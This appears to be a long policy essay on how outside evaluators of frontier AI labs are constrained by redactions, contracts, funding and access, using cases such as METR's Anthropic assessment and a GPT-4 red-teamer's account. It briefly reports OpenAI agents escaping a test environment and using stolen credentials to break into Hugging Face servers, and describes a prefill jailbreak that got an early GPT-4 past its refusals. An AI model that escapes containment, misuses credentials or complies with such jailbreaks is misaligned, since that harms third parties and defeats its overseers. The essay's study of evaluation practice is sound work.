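The non-profit evaluator METR has worked under terms that let readers know more about what is missing. In a pilot that began in February 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm there. According to METR's description of the process, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could use in the public one.

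The companies therefore kept control of their evidence, much as OpenAI does in its contracts. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to tell whether the conclusions rest on hidden evidence, and treat them with more caution if they do.

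METR has also given readers an independent opinion on a developer's redactions. When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on the risk of its models committing sabotage, METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted version and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

A company can withhold evidence by redacting it or by leaving it out from the start. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether it was appropriate to exclude this material.

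METR could still criticise Anthropic's report in public. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, but wrote that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR reviewed the planned changes. METR published both reviews and recommended that people read the original one.

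### Common standards for evaluators

Evaluators who negotiate alone may accept restrictions they would resist as a group. The AI Evaluator Forum has issued a standard for transparent independent assessments, AEF-1, and a letter with related guidelines. SecureBio says it aims to follow both, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of the assessment against AEF-1. The shorter public version lists the dates of access and the model versions SecureBio tested, and it explains who chose the methods.

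SecureBio's adoption of the standard does not bind OpenAI. If a contract requires the developer's approval, an evaluator that has promised to be transparent must either get that approval or turn down the work. A standard like AEF-1 would have more force if developers wrote its terms into their contracts.

*Audit Cards* (2025) shows why such standards are needed. The paper examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. It proposes that every report cover six subjects:

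- who the evaluators are
- what they set out to assess
- their methods
- the access and other resources they had
- how they protected the integrity of the process
- who reviewed the work

Some of these details could count as contract terms, which OpenAI's confidentiality clause covers, so an evaluator might need permission just to explain the conditions it worked under.

Evaluators also need some secrecy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator's independence and results are hard to trust if the evaluator has too little privacy. Privacy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions. OpenAI says it offers "zero-data retention" where evaluators need it, meaning it does not keep their requests or the model's answers.

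### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best example of deep access combined with heavy redaction. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can test for them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list, which also includes measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

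*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests for access. METR worked only from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

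Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The assessment reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

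METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing material. Readers therefore have to take on trust much of what they are told about whether progress will keep accelerating.

The evidence that remained public is too weak to establish the conclusion by itself. It consists mainly of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Someone with only the public figures could not tell whether progress had barely accelerated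 or nearly tripled in speed. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. Because of the redactions, other specialists could not check METR's calculations or offer their own interpretations, which might have differed.

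Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors can keep a client's records private and still be useful because everyone knows the rules they apply. AI evaluators are often still working out what counts as good evidence, and other researchers can't help with that if they never see the evidence.

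METR contradicted Anthropic despite the company's redactions. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

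The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Without access to the private report, METR could not have shown that the public version was more reassuring.

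Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October while METR's assessment was still under way, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

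### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators with this kind of access depend on the company's employees, who find the data and explain what it means. Those employees have confidentiality duties of their own. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, and at least one of them says he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. The third employee, Jasmine Wang,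 was a programme manager on the safety team.

News of the dismissals came out on 1 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a statement in which OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

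The three responded in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak says he was told, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

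The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information, but they disagree about whether the three broke the rules and why OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI has not published the specific violations it alleges, so outsiders cannot compare them with its policies. Korbak's role as METR's contact is clear, but the evidence that contact with METR was a reason for the dismissals comes mainly from his account of a conversation. The reason Wang says she was given has no obvious connection with METR. Korbak could have been authorised to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. A written record of what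 he had permission to share would help to settle whether he did.

### Three reasons for secrecy

A company might keep a finding secret because publishing it would endanger the public, help competitors or embarrass the company. Anthropic gives the first two reasons in its October update, saying that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI cites confidential information, intellectual property and factual accuracy. Neither company mentions its reputation, but rules written for the other purposes can protect it too.

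| Rule | Public safety | Trade secrets | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves every publication | Can hold back a working jailbreak | Can hold back technical details | Can also hold back a bad result |
| Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets | Protection may run out while the information is still dangerous | Protection lasts as long as the secret | Protection runs out, usually after the model is obsolete |
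| Developer redacts, and the evaluator can tell readers | Can hold back dangerous details | Can hold back technical details | Protects little if the conclusions stay public |
| Publication after a fixed delay | Gives the developer time to fix a flaw | Protects only until the delay ends | Only postpones the embarrassment |

OpenAI's two-year limit is much better suited to protecting trade secrets than public safety. A method for getting dangerous biological advice out of a model might have no commercial value, so the duty to keep it secret would end after two years, while a harmless detail about training could stay secret indefinitely. After those two years, the method might still work on a model that people had downloaded, and the advice would be as dangerous as before.

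A rule designed only for public safety could be much narrower. In a piece that AISI summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold details of jailbreaks and sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Withholding these details would prevent some misuse and keep test questions out of training data. An evaluator could still publish an overall score, or report that a safeguard had failed and the developer had repaired it.

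Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment is harder to classify. Information that would speed up other developers is a trade secret in the ordinary sense. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. If faster progress is dangerous, keeping the methods secret could also protect the public, but it hides evidence people need to judge how urgent a slowdown is.

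An outside reviewer could check whether a redaction is justified without publishing the redacted material. METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, but in November 2026 it recorded the company's reason for redacting without endorsing it. A UK parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information because the material was too commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give the company less choice about who sees the evidence.

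## What makes outsiders report candidly, and what deters them?

Outsiders allowed to publish a damaging finding may still soften it or leave it out. They may also hold back earlier, when deciding whether to follow up an odd result or how bluntly to describe it to the developer. Contracts have little influence on these choices, which depend more on what outsiders expect to gain or lose.

### What outsiders gain

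OpenAI offers all its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both. Some decline because of their organisation's philosophy. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, but an assessor might still expect a favourable report to bring more work.

Some specialists cannot accept payment because their employers restrict paid outside work. SecureBio tells experts who want to contribute tasks to one of its projects that it can discuss another form of acknowledgement.

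Free use of models is also valuable to organisations that run large tests. Barnes, the founder of METR, writes that AI companies give METR free access for its evaluations, and several also do so for its other research. Barnes gives this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

Early access can be exciting in itself. Nathan Labenz (2023), in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, calls it "thrilling" to have used GPT-4 months before the public did. Early access can also bring prestige. OpenAI featured Labenz's company on its website, and he said on a podcast that his team was proud of this (transcript republished by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation).

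Academics need publications, so they have a reason to please a developer whose contract lets it block a paper. Testers may also hope to work for a developer one day, and the high pay gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Barnes mentions the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as a difficulty for METR's recruitment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold shares in frontier companies, and recommends that lead auditors own none in the company they audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs.

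Many people also test models because they want them to be safer. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners who study red teaming. Some became interested after seeing users get round safeguards and share the conversations online. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or were responding to their organisations' priorities. One interviewee said, "We really care about fixing vulnerabilities after red teaming."

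People were doing this kind of testing before there were many jobs in it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 interviews with people who deliberately provoked harmful or unintended output from language models. They had varied jobs, and formal red teams for such models barely existed at the time.

A sense of public duty can lead testers to speak openly even about a company that chose them. In April 2023, the Financial Times (2023) quoted members of the GPT-4 red team. One of them, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, warned that ChatGPT's new plug-ins, which let it use other companies' services, could leave humans "out of the loop".

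Testers who hope to change a decision need to see that the developer acts on what they report. SecureBio had good evidence of this in 2026, when OpenAI supplied a repaired version of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after receiving SecureBio's preliminary findings. Labenz's experience in 2022 was very different.

### Nathan Labenz and GPT-4

Labenz worked at Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements. Waymark was a small OpenAI customer known for useful feedback, and in August 2022 OpenAI gave it a preview of the model that became GPT-4. Labenz thought OpenAI's staff underestimated the model. He asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team.

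He then spent two months testing the model for about 80 hours a week, unpaid. He had heard that other testers received $100 an hour, but nobody at OpenAI mentioned it to him and he never asked. By his account, the team had about 30 members, only half of them engaged, and OpenAI gave them little guidance.

The first version Labenz tested would help with anything. When he posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in AI and named some. OpenAI later gave him a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused to explain how to kill as many people as possible, but answered when Labenz wrote the first few words of a reply that complied. OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce the fault, so he sent them screenshots.

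Labenz thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release, but worried that OpenAI's ability to control its models was not keeping up with what they could do. He asked whether the company had set conditions for the release and whether it had a plan for more powerful models. Staff said they had a plan but could not share it. He told them he felt obliged to take his concerns to someone more senior. As he remembers it, they neither encouraged nor forbade this.

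Friends in AI safety research advised Labenz to approach OpenAI's board. The member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and promised to look into his concerns. Meanwhile, another tester had told OpenAI what Labenz was doing. The company removed Labenz from the red team, saying it had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI. The board member then wrote that Labenz was reportedly guilty of "indiscretions" and that the matter would stay inside the company.

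Labenz also says OpenAI staff later told him he had seen only a brief, early stage of their work. After ChatGPT's launch, he urged them to tell testers more about their plans, since leaving people alone with alarming results could harm their mental health or radicalise them. They replied that they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently. He found ChatGPT's safeguards much better than those he had tested, and came to think the company was more serious about safety than he had feared.

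This is Labenz's own account, given a year later, and he acknowledges that his memory of the board conversation may have changed with retelling. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in keeping an unreleased model secret, and Labenz had described the model to people outside the company. But he had also taken his concern to the board, whose job was to oversee OpenAI, and he lost his access soon afterwards. Other testers who heard about this could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to say nothing.

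Labenz kept the story to himself until November 2023, partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. Refusing payment for the testing had not made him independent, because Waymark still benefited from being on OpenAI's website.

He also had little sign that OpenAI was using one of his reports. He had shown that GPT-4 would play a criminal trying to trick a particular person into revealing sensitive information. He tried the same request on each new version and told OpenAI that it still worked. The company thanked him, but no version refused the request until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, and a subtler wording still succeeded. Testers have less reason to keep reporting when they see no change.

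### How evaluators fund themselves

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it and is funded mainly by donations. METR says its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also bars donations from employees of frontier companies, although Barnes had earlier described it as open to accepting them within limits. It says independent funding helps it pursue the most promising research and keep its work accurate.

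Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging clients for evaluations. Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate because it wants evaluation to develop into a well-established industry. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments.

| Evaluator | What it accepts from developers | Main limits |
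|---|---|---|
| METR | No money, but a significant amount of free model use | No donations from frontier companies' employees |
| SecureBio | Costs of some assessments | Discloses in each public report whether it received funding; payment cannot depend on results |
| Apollo Research | Fair market payment | No payment that depends on results; no other grants or investments from clients; staff with a financial interest take no part |

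Donations also create dependence. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the funder invited proposals for work on AI evaluations, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. An organisation that relies on one large donor may hesitate to publish something the donor would dislike. A donor worried mainly about AI risk, for example, might dislike a finding that a model is fairly safe.

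METR also differs less from the other two than it seems to, because it still needs developers to give it access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) distinguishes between resources that evaluators control and resources that a provider can withdraw. It counts a philanthropic grant as the first kind because the evaluator has it for the whole funded period, whereas credits from a provider give the evaluator only partial control. The paper also cites research by Whittaker, who argues that dependence on industry pressures researchers to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

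METR says the need for good working relationships with the four developers in its 2026 pilot influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. Each company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

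METR stands by its conclusions, and any careful author might leave out a weak or irrelevant claim. But an evaluator with no relationship to protect might have pressed for more disclosure or compared the four companies openly. METR itself wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

### What a critical report can cost

Suppose a small evaluator has one client, a developer that pays it $200,000 a year. If a critical report lowers the chance that the developer renews the contract by 20 percentage points, the evaluator's expected loss from writing one is 20% of $200,000, or $40,000. These invented figures make it easier to compare ways of paying evaluators.

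| Arrangement | What the report puts at risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One client, with yearly renewal | 20 points on $200,000 | $40,000, or 20% of yearly income |
| Five such clients, and only the criticised one reacts | 20 points on $200,000 | $40,000, or 4% of yearly income |
| Five such clients, and the other four each become 5 points less likely to renew | 20 points on $200,000 and 5 points on $800,000 | $80,000, or 8% of yearly income |
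| One client that has guaranteed next year's payment | Nothing next year | $0 next year |
| A pooled fund that chooses the evaluator, where criticism costs 2 points | 2 points on $200,000 | $4,000, or 2% of yearly income |

Having several clients makes it easier for an evaluator to survive losing a contract, although the loss in dollars is the same. An evaluator with only one client would probably have to close. Having several clients offers less protection if developers dislike hiring an evaluator that has criticised a competitor.

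A guarantee may only postpone the problem. If the developer still holds the report against the evaluator when it next decides on a contract, and that contract is worth $400,000 over two years, the evaluator's expected loss is $80,000. A long, non-renewable contract would avoid this, but when it ended the developer would lose an evaluator that had learned how its systems work.

Candour can also earn an evaluator money. If the critical report raised the evaluator's chance of winning a $200,000 grant from someone else by 10 percentage points, the expected gain of $20,000 would offset half of the original loss. Evaluators that publish their own reports are more likely to benefit this way, because donors and other clients can see the work.

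The same calculation applies to an organisation that accepts no money but receives $200,000 worth of free model use. It may understate the loss, because the organisation can replace money from another source, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model.

### Legal risk and strain

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as lost access. Without a safe harbour, even a weak threat can deter someone who would have to pay a lawyer to answer it. An academic testing a model alone is more exposed than an evaluator whose contract authorises the work.

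Testing can also harm the people who do it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews by Zhang and colleagues, who found that red teamers suffered from poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger. Some also experienced moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong.

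Pendse and colleagues think red teaming differs from moderating other people's posts because red teamers take an active part. A red teamer may have to write as a white supremacist or a murderer, lead the model into producing something horrible, record it and start again. Knowing that the victim is not real may not prevent distress. In a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. The stress was weaker but still measurable when they could communicate with the learner only through text.

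In one study, Anthropic measured the well-being of its red teamers and found that they felt positively about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there had been little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, so it is hard to estimate how common serious harm is.

Strain can make reports less complete. A tester who dreads a subject may stop at the model's first refusal, or drop out without explaining why. Confidentiality can make the strain worse because testers may be unable to talk about what they saw or to find out whether their work helped anyone. Many are not regular employees, so they may lack health benefits that would cover treatment.

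The 2024 paper suggests warning testers about disturbing material, encouraging breaks, monitoring their mood, and letting them opt out or choose subjects they can tolerate. These measures could help people continue longer and report more. But a developer that lets testers avoid a subject also has to check that someone else covers it, or the most disturbing hazards could get the least attention.

### The fear of spreading a danger

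A specialist who explains why a model's answer is dangerous may have to supply the step the model got wrong. The developer could then keep that explanation in its records, where more staff could read it and a thief could steal it, and it might even end up in training data. If only a few people know the correct step, a conscientious specialist has a good reason to keep quiet. That reason is much weaker if the model already gives the whole answer to anyone who asks.

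Fear of information hazards also played a part in the Labenz case. As he understands it, the tester who reported him worried that the race to build AI would speed up if more people learned such a powerful model was possible. That report helped stop Labenz from raising a safety concern. Labenz also kept his fraud example private, partly so that criminals would not copy it.

Evaluators have developed rules so that staff do not have to make these decisions alone. To decide what to withhold, SecureBio checks an established set of topics that models should refuse, consults people in universities, civil society and government, or does both. It says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse of its tests even if a developer broke the contract. It may also change or decline an evaluation if the protections are inadequate. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information,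 but they have no authority to hide poor results.

Apollo starts each project at its most restrictive level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share the work more widely must justify doing so. This makes accidental leaks less likely, but it may also delay warnings.

Each expert on a panel could report in stages, first telling the developer that an answer crossed a particular threshold and how confident they are, without supplying details the answer left out. If the developer needed more to fix the problem, the expert could explain further in person to one named specialist. This would work only if the developer told panel members in advance who that specialist was and how it would store what they said.

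### Lessons from auditing and aviation

Public companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so financial auditors face much the same conflict of interest as paid AI evaluators. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects parts of the auditors' work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must pay fees to support the board. An auditor that is too lenient with a client therefore risks being caught by an inspector whose budget does not depend on pleasing that client.

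Credit ratings show the risk of letting clients shop for the answer they want. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

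These comparisons suggest that a rule against paying for a particular result is not enough, because the hope of repeat business can have a similar effect. But AI developers have less reason to shop around for a lenient evaluator, since they can usually release a model without any evaluator's approval. They may instead stop inviting an evaluator that is too critical. Financial auditors can cite established accounting rules when a client objects, but AI evaluators often have to defend their methods as well as their findings. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell whether an evaluator left out an unfavourable judgement for good scientific reasons.

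The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States is a model for protecting people who report. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and removes identifying details before sharing a report. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents.

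The aviation reporting system works partly because the organisation that receives the reports cannot punish the people who send them. AI testers usually report to the company that decides whether to invite them back. But pilots mostly need protection from punishment for their own mistakes, whereas AI testers describe faults in someone else's product. A regulator can protect pilots by promising not to fine them, but it cannot easily make a developer want to work with testers who criticise its product.

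It is also easier to keep one pilot among thousands anonymous than one member of a small panel. An account of a runway near miss rarely helps anyone cause a crash, but a detailed report of a jailbreak may give an attacker exact instructions. An AI version of the aviation system would need much tighter control over what it published.

### Proposed remedies

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make frontier companies pay into a common fund. An administrator governed by neither the companies nor the evaluators would collect the fees. It would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, never for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the company nor the original evaluator could veto.

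A voluntary fund would be easier to start but less secure. Meta set up a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and gave the trust an initial $130 million over six years. The trust protects board members from direct pressure because Meta does not hold their contracts. But Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still depends on Meta to add money.

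Pooled money would do little good if developers could still choose who received it. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a committee would assign evaluators according to their expertise, security, capacity and past work. The developer could object if an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. Britain's financial regulator can already order a firm to pay for an independent review, and can choose the reviewer itself.

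Assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can test for the most serious dangers. A committee choosing an evaluator to test for biological weapons risks might find only two or three suitable candidates, all with past ties to the developer. A new evaluator would have fewer ties but would need time to learn the company's systems. Developers would still control access to the model, and could answer questions slowly or provide very little information. Pooled funding would therefore help SecureBio and Apollo more than METR, which already takes no money from companies but still depends on them for access.

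Legal duties could reduce that dependence. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could then no longer respond to criticism by ending its audits, although it could try to change auditors. California's new law is weaker in this respect because it sets up a system for approving independent evaluators but does not require any company to use one.

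Disclosure is cheaper and can start without a new law. *Audit Cards* recommends that each report explain how the developer selected and paid the evaluator, and what the contract and any non-disclosure agreement required. It also recommends that reports address "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an evaluator that will give the answer it wants. Readers can then decide how much to trust the findings. But disclosure leaves the incentives in place, and readers of METR's pilot report still cannot tell which unflattering claims the report omitted. Unlike individual reports, a public register of every assessment, including those that a company ended early, would make it impossible to end one without the public knowing.

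Anonymous channels could protect individual testers from losing work, but only if the developer could not work out who wrote a report. Quoting a model's answer may identify the tester, because the developer can search its logs for the same conversation. A developer also cannot ask an anonymous tester how to reproduce a fault, or judge whether they have the expertise to recognise a real danger.

A confidential intermediary would avoid some of these problems. As in aviation, it would know who the reporter was, ask follow-up questions and remove identifying details before passing the concern on. It could also contact a developer's board or a regulator if the safety team did not respond. But an intermediary might not have protected Labenz, who by his own estimate wrote about half the posts in the red team's channel for a while. In a group that small, OpenAI could probably have guessed who had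 complained.

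## Whose knowledge do developers still miss?

Even a candid tester can report only what they know, and only to a developer that asks. Developers differ widely in whom they ask and how much they disclose about this. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared how eight developers used outside testers before releasing their models. The institute's later comparison, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June.

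### No testing or no disclosure?

| Developer | Outside testing reported in November 2025 | Outside testing reported in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research | AISI |
| OpenAI | Nine organisations, including two government institutes | Five organisations, including two government institutes |
| Google DeepMind | Testers took part, but the company did not name them | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
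| Meta | No mention | Eight organisations |
| xAI | Testers took part, but the company did not name them | Not specified |
| Z.ai (China) | A Chinese government research academy | The company says it commissioned none |
| DeepSeek (China) | No mention | No mention |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No mention | No mention |
| Mistral (France) | Not in the comparison | No mention |

Z.ai is the only company that says outright that it commissioned no outside testing of its latest model, GLM-5. It reported that an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology evaluated an earlier model for "general safety issues".

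The other companies' silence is harder to interpret. In 2025 xAI told the institute that outsiders had tested a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks, the longest access any of the companies reported, but it didn't name the testers. In 2026 xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and its published account of Grok 4.1 mentions no outside testers. It may have stopped using them, or it may just have stopped answering questions about them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey either, so they too may have had outside testing that they didn't disclose. The silence from Mistral and xAI is more surprising because both have signed the part of the EU Code that calls for outside evaluators.

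In the index, seven experts also gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, and failed Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades partly measure openness, so a company that tests thoroughly in secret would get a worse grade than its testing deserves. But nobody outside such a company can learn from its tests or point out gaps in them.

New state laws may make it harder for developers to stay silent about outside evaluation. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement whenever they release a new frontier model. A developer could meet this requirement without publishing what the evaluators found. OpenAI told the institute that some evaluators, such as the US and British government institutes, prefer to keep their full findings private. Competitors and the public then lack knowledge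 that the developer has.

The institute also looked for independent reviews of the companies' own tests, in which outsiders check whether the results are accurate and properly interpreted. It found none for the nine companies' leading models. OpenAI's methodology review for gpt-oss shows that such a review is possible, but gpt-oss was not one of those models.

Governments can fill some of the gaps by testing models without an invitation. For example, the US testing centre CAISI assessed Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.2, but finished too late to affect the company's decision to release it.

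### Which dangers get outside attention?

The table shows the outside testers that the Future of Life Institute lists for four models from the first half of 2026.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Muse Spark (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None listed | SecureBio, CAISI | Covered | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
| Cybersecurity | AISI | Irregular, CAISI, AISI, other red teamers | Covered | Irregular |
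| Chemical, radiological and nuclear | None listed | None listed | Covered | None listed |
| Deception and loss of control | AISI | Apollo Research | Covered | Apollo Research |
| Manipulation | None listed | None listed | Covered | None listed |

Google's three testers covered all these subjects between them, but the institute's list does not show who tested what. It also groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, so most of the work may have been on biology. Meta had two other companies, Scale AI and HandshakeAI, test whether Muse Spark would resist harmful requests and jailbreaks.

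Cybersecurity and loss of control received outside attention for all four models, and biology for three. But relatively few organisations do the work on deception and loss of control. Apollo Research tested three of the four models, so if its methods miss something, three competing developers may miss it too. METR also studies loss of control, but the institute notes that its work for OpenAI did not directly concern GPT-5.5.

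Chemical risks get less attention. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5 in 2025 included two government institutes that covered chemical as well as biological risks. OpenAI's list for GPT-5.5 includes only biology and cybersecurity for CAISI, and only cybersecurity for AISI. Anthropic's expert testing of Claude Mythos Preview included only two chemical specialists. Radiological risks appear even less often, although Nemesys Insights' study for Amazon gave some reason to worry about them.

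Manipulation is the clearest gap. Anthropic ran its own tests of Opus 4.7, using scenarios about discouraging people from voting and dividing a country politically. It concluded that a person would still have to direct most steps of such a campaign. In a Google study with human participants, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed beliefs more effectively than material made without AI, but not enough to reach the company's alert threshold. Outsiders also tested the Gemini models for radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. The institute found no tests of manipulation, internal or external, in the documents for GPT-5.5 or Muse Spark.

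Named contributors to some models from the second half of 2026 also come mainly from biology and cybersecurity. The next table draws on system cards and the testers' own published reports. It is incomplete, since some contributors may be anonymous.

| Model | Outside contributors | What they worked on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Irregular, AISI | Hacking |
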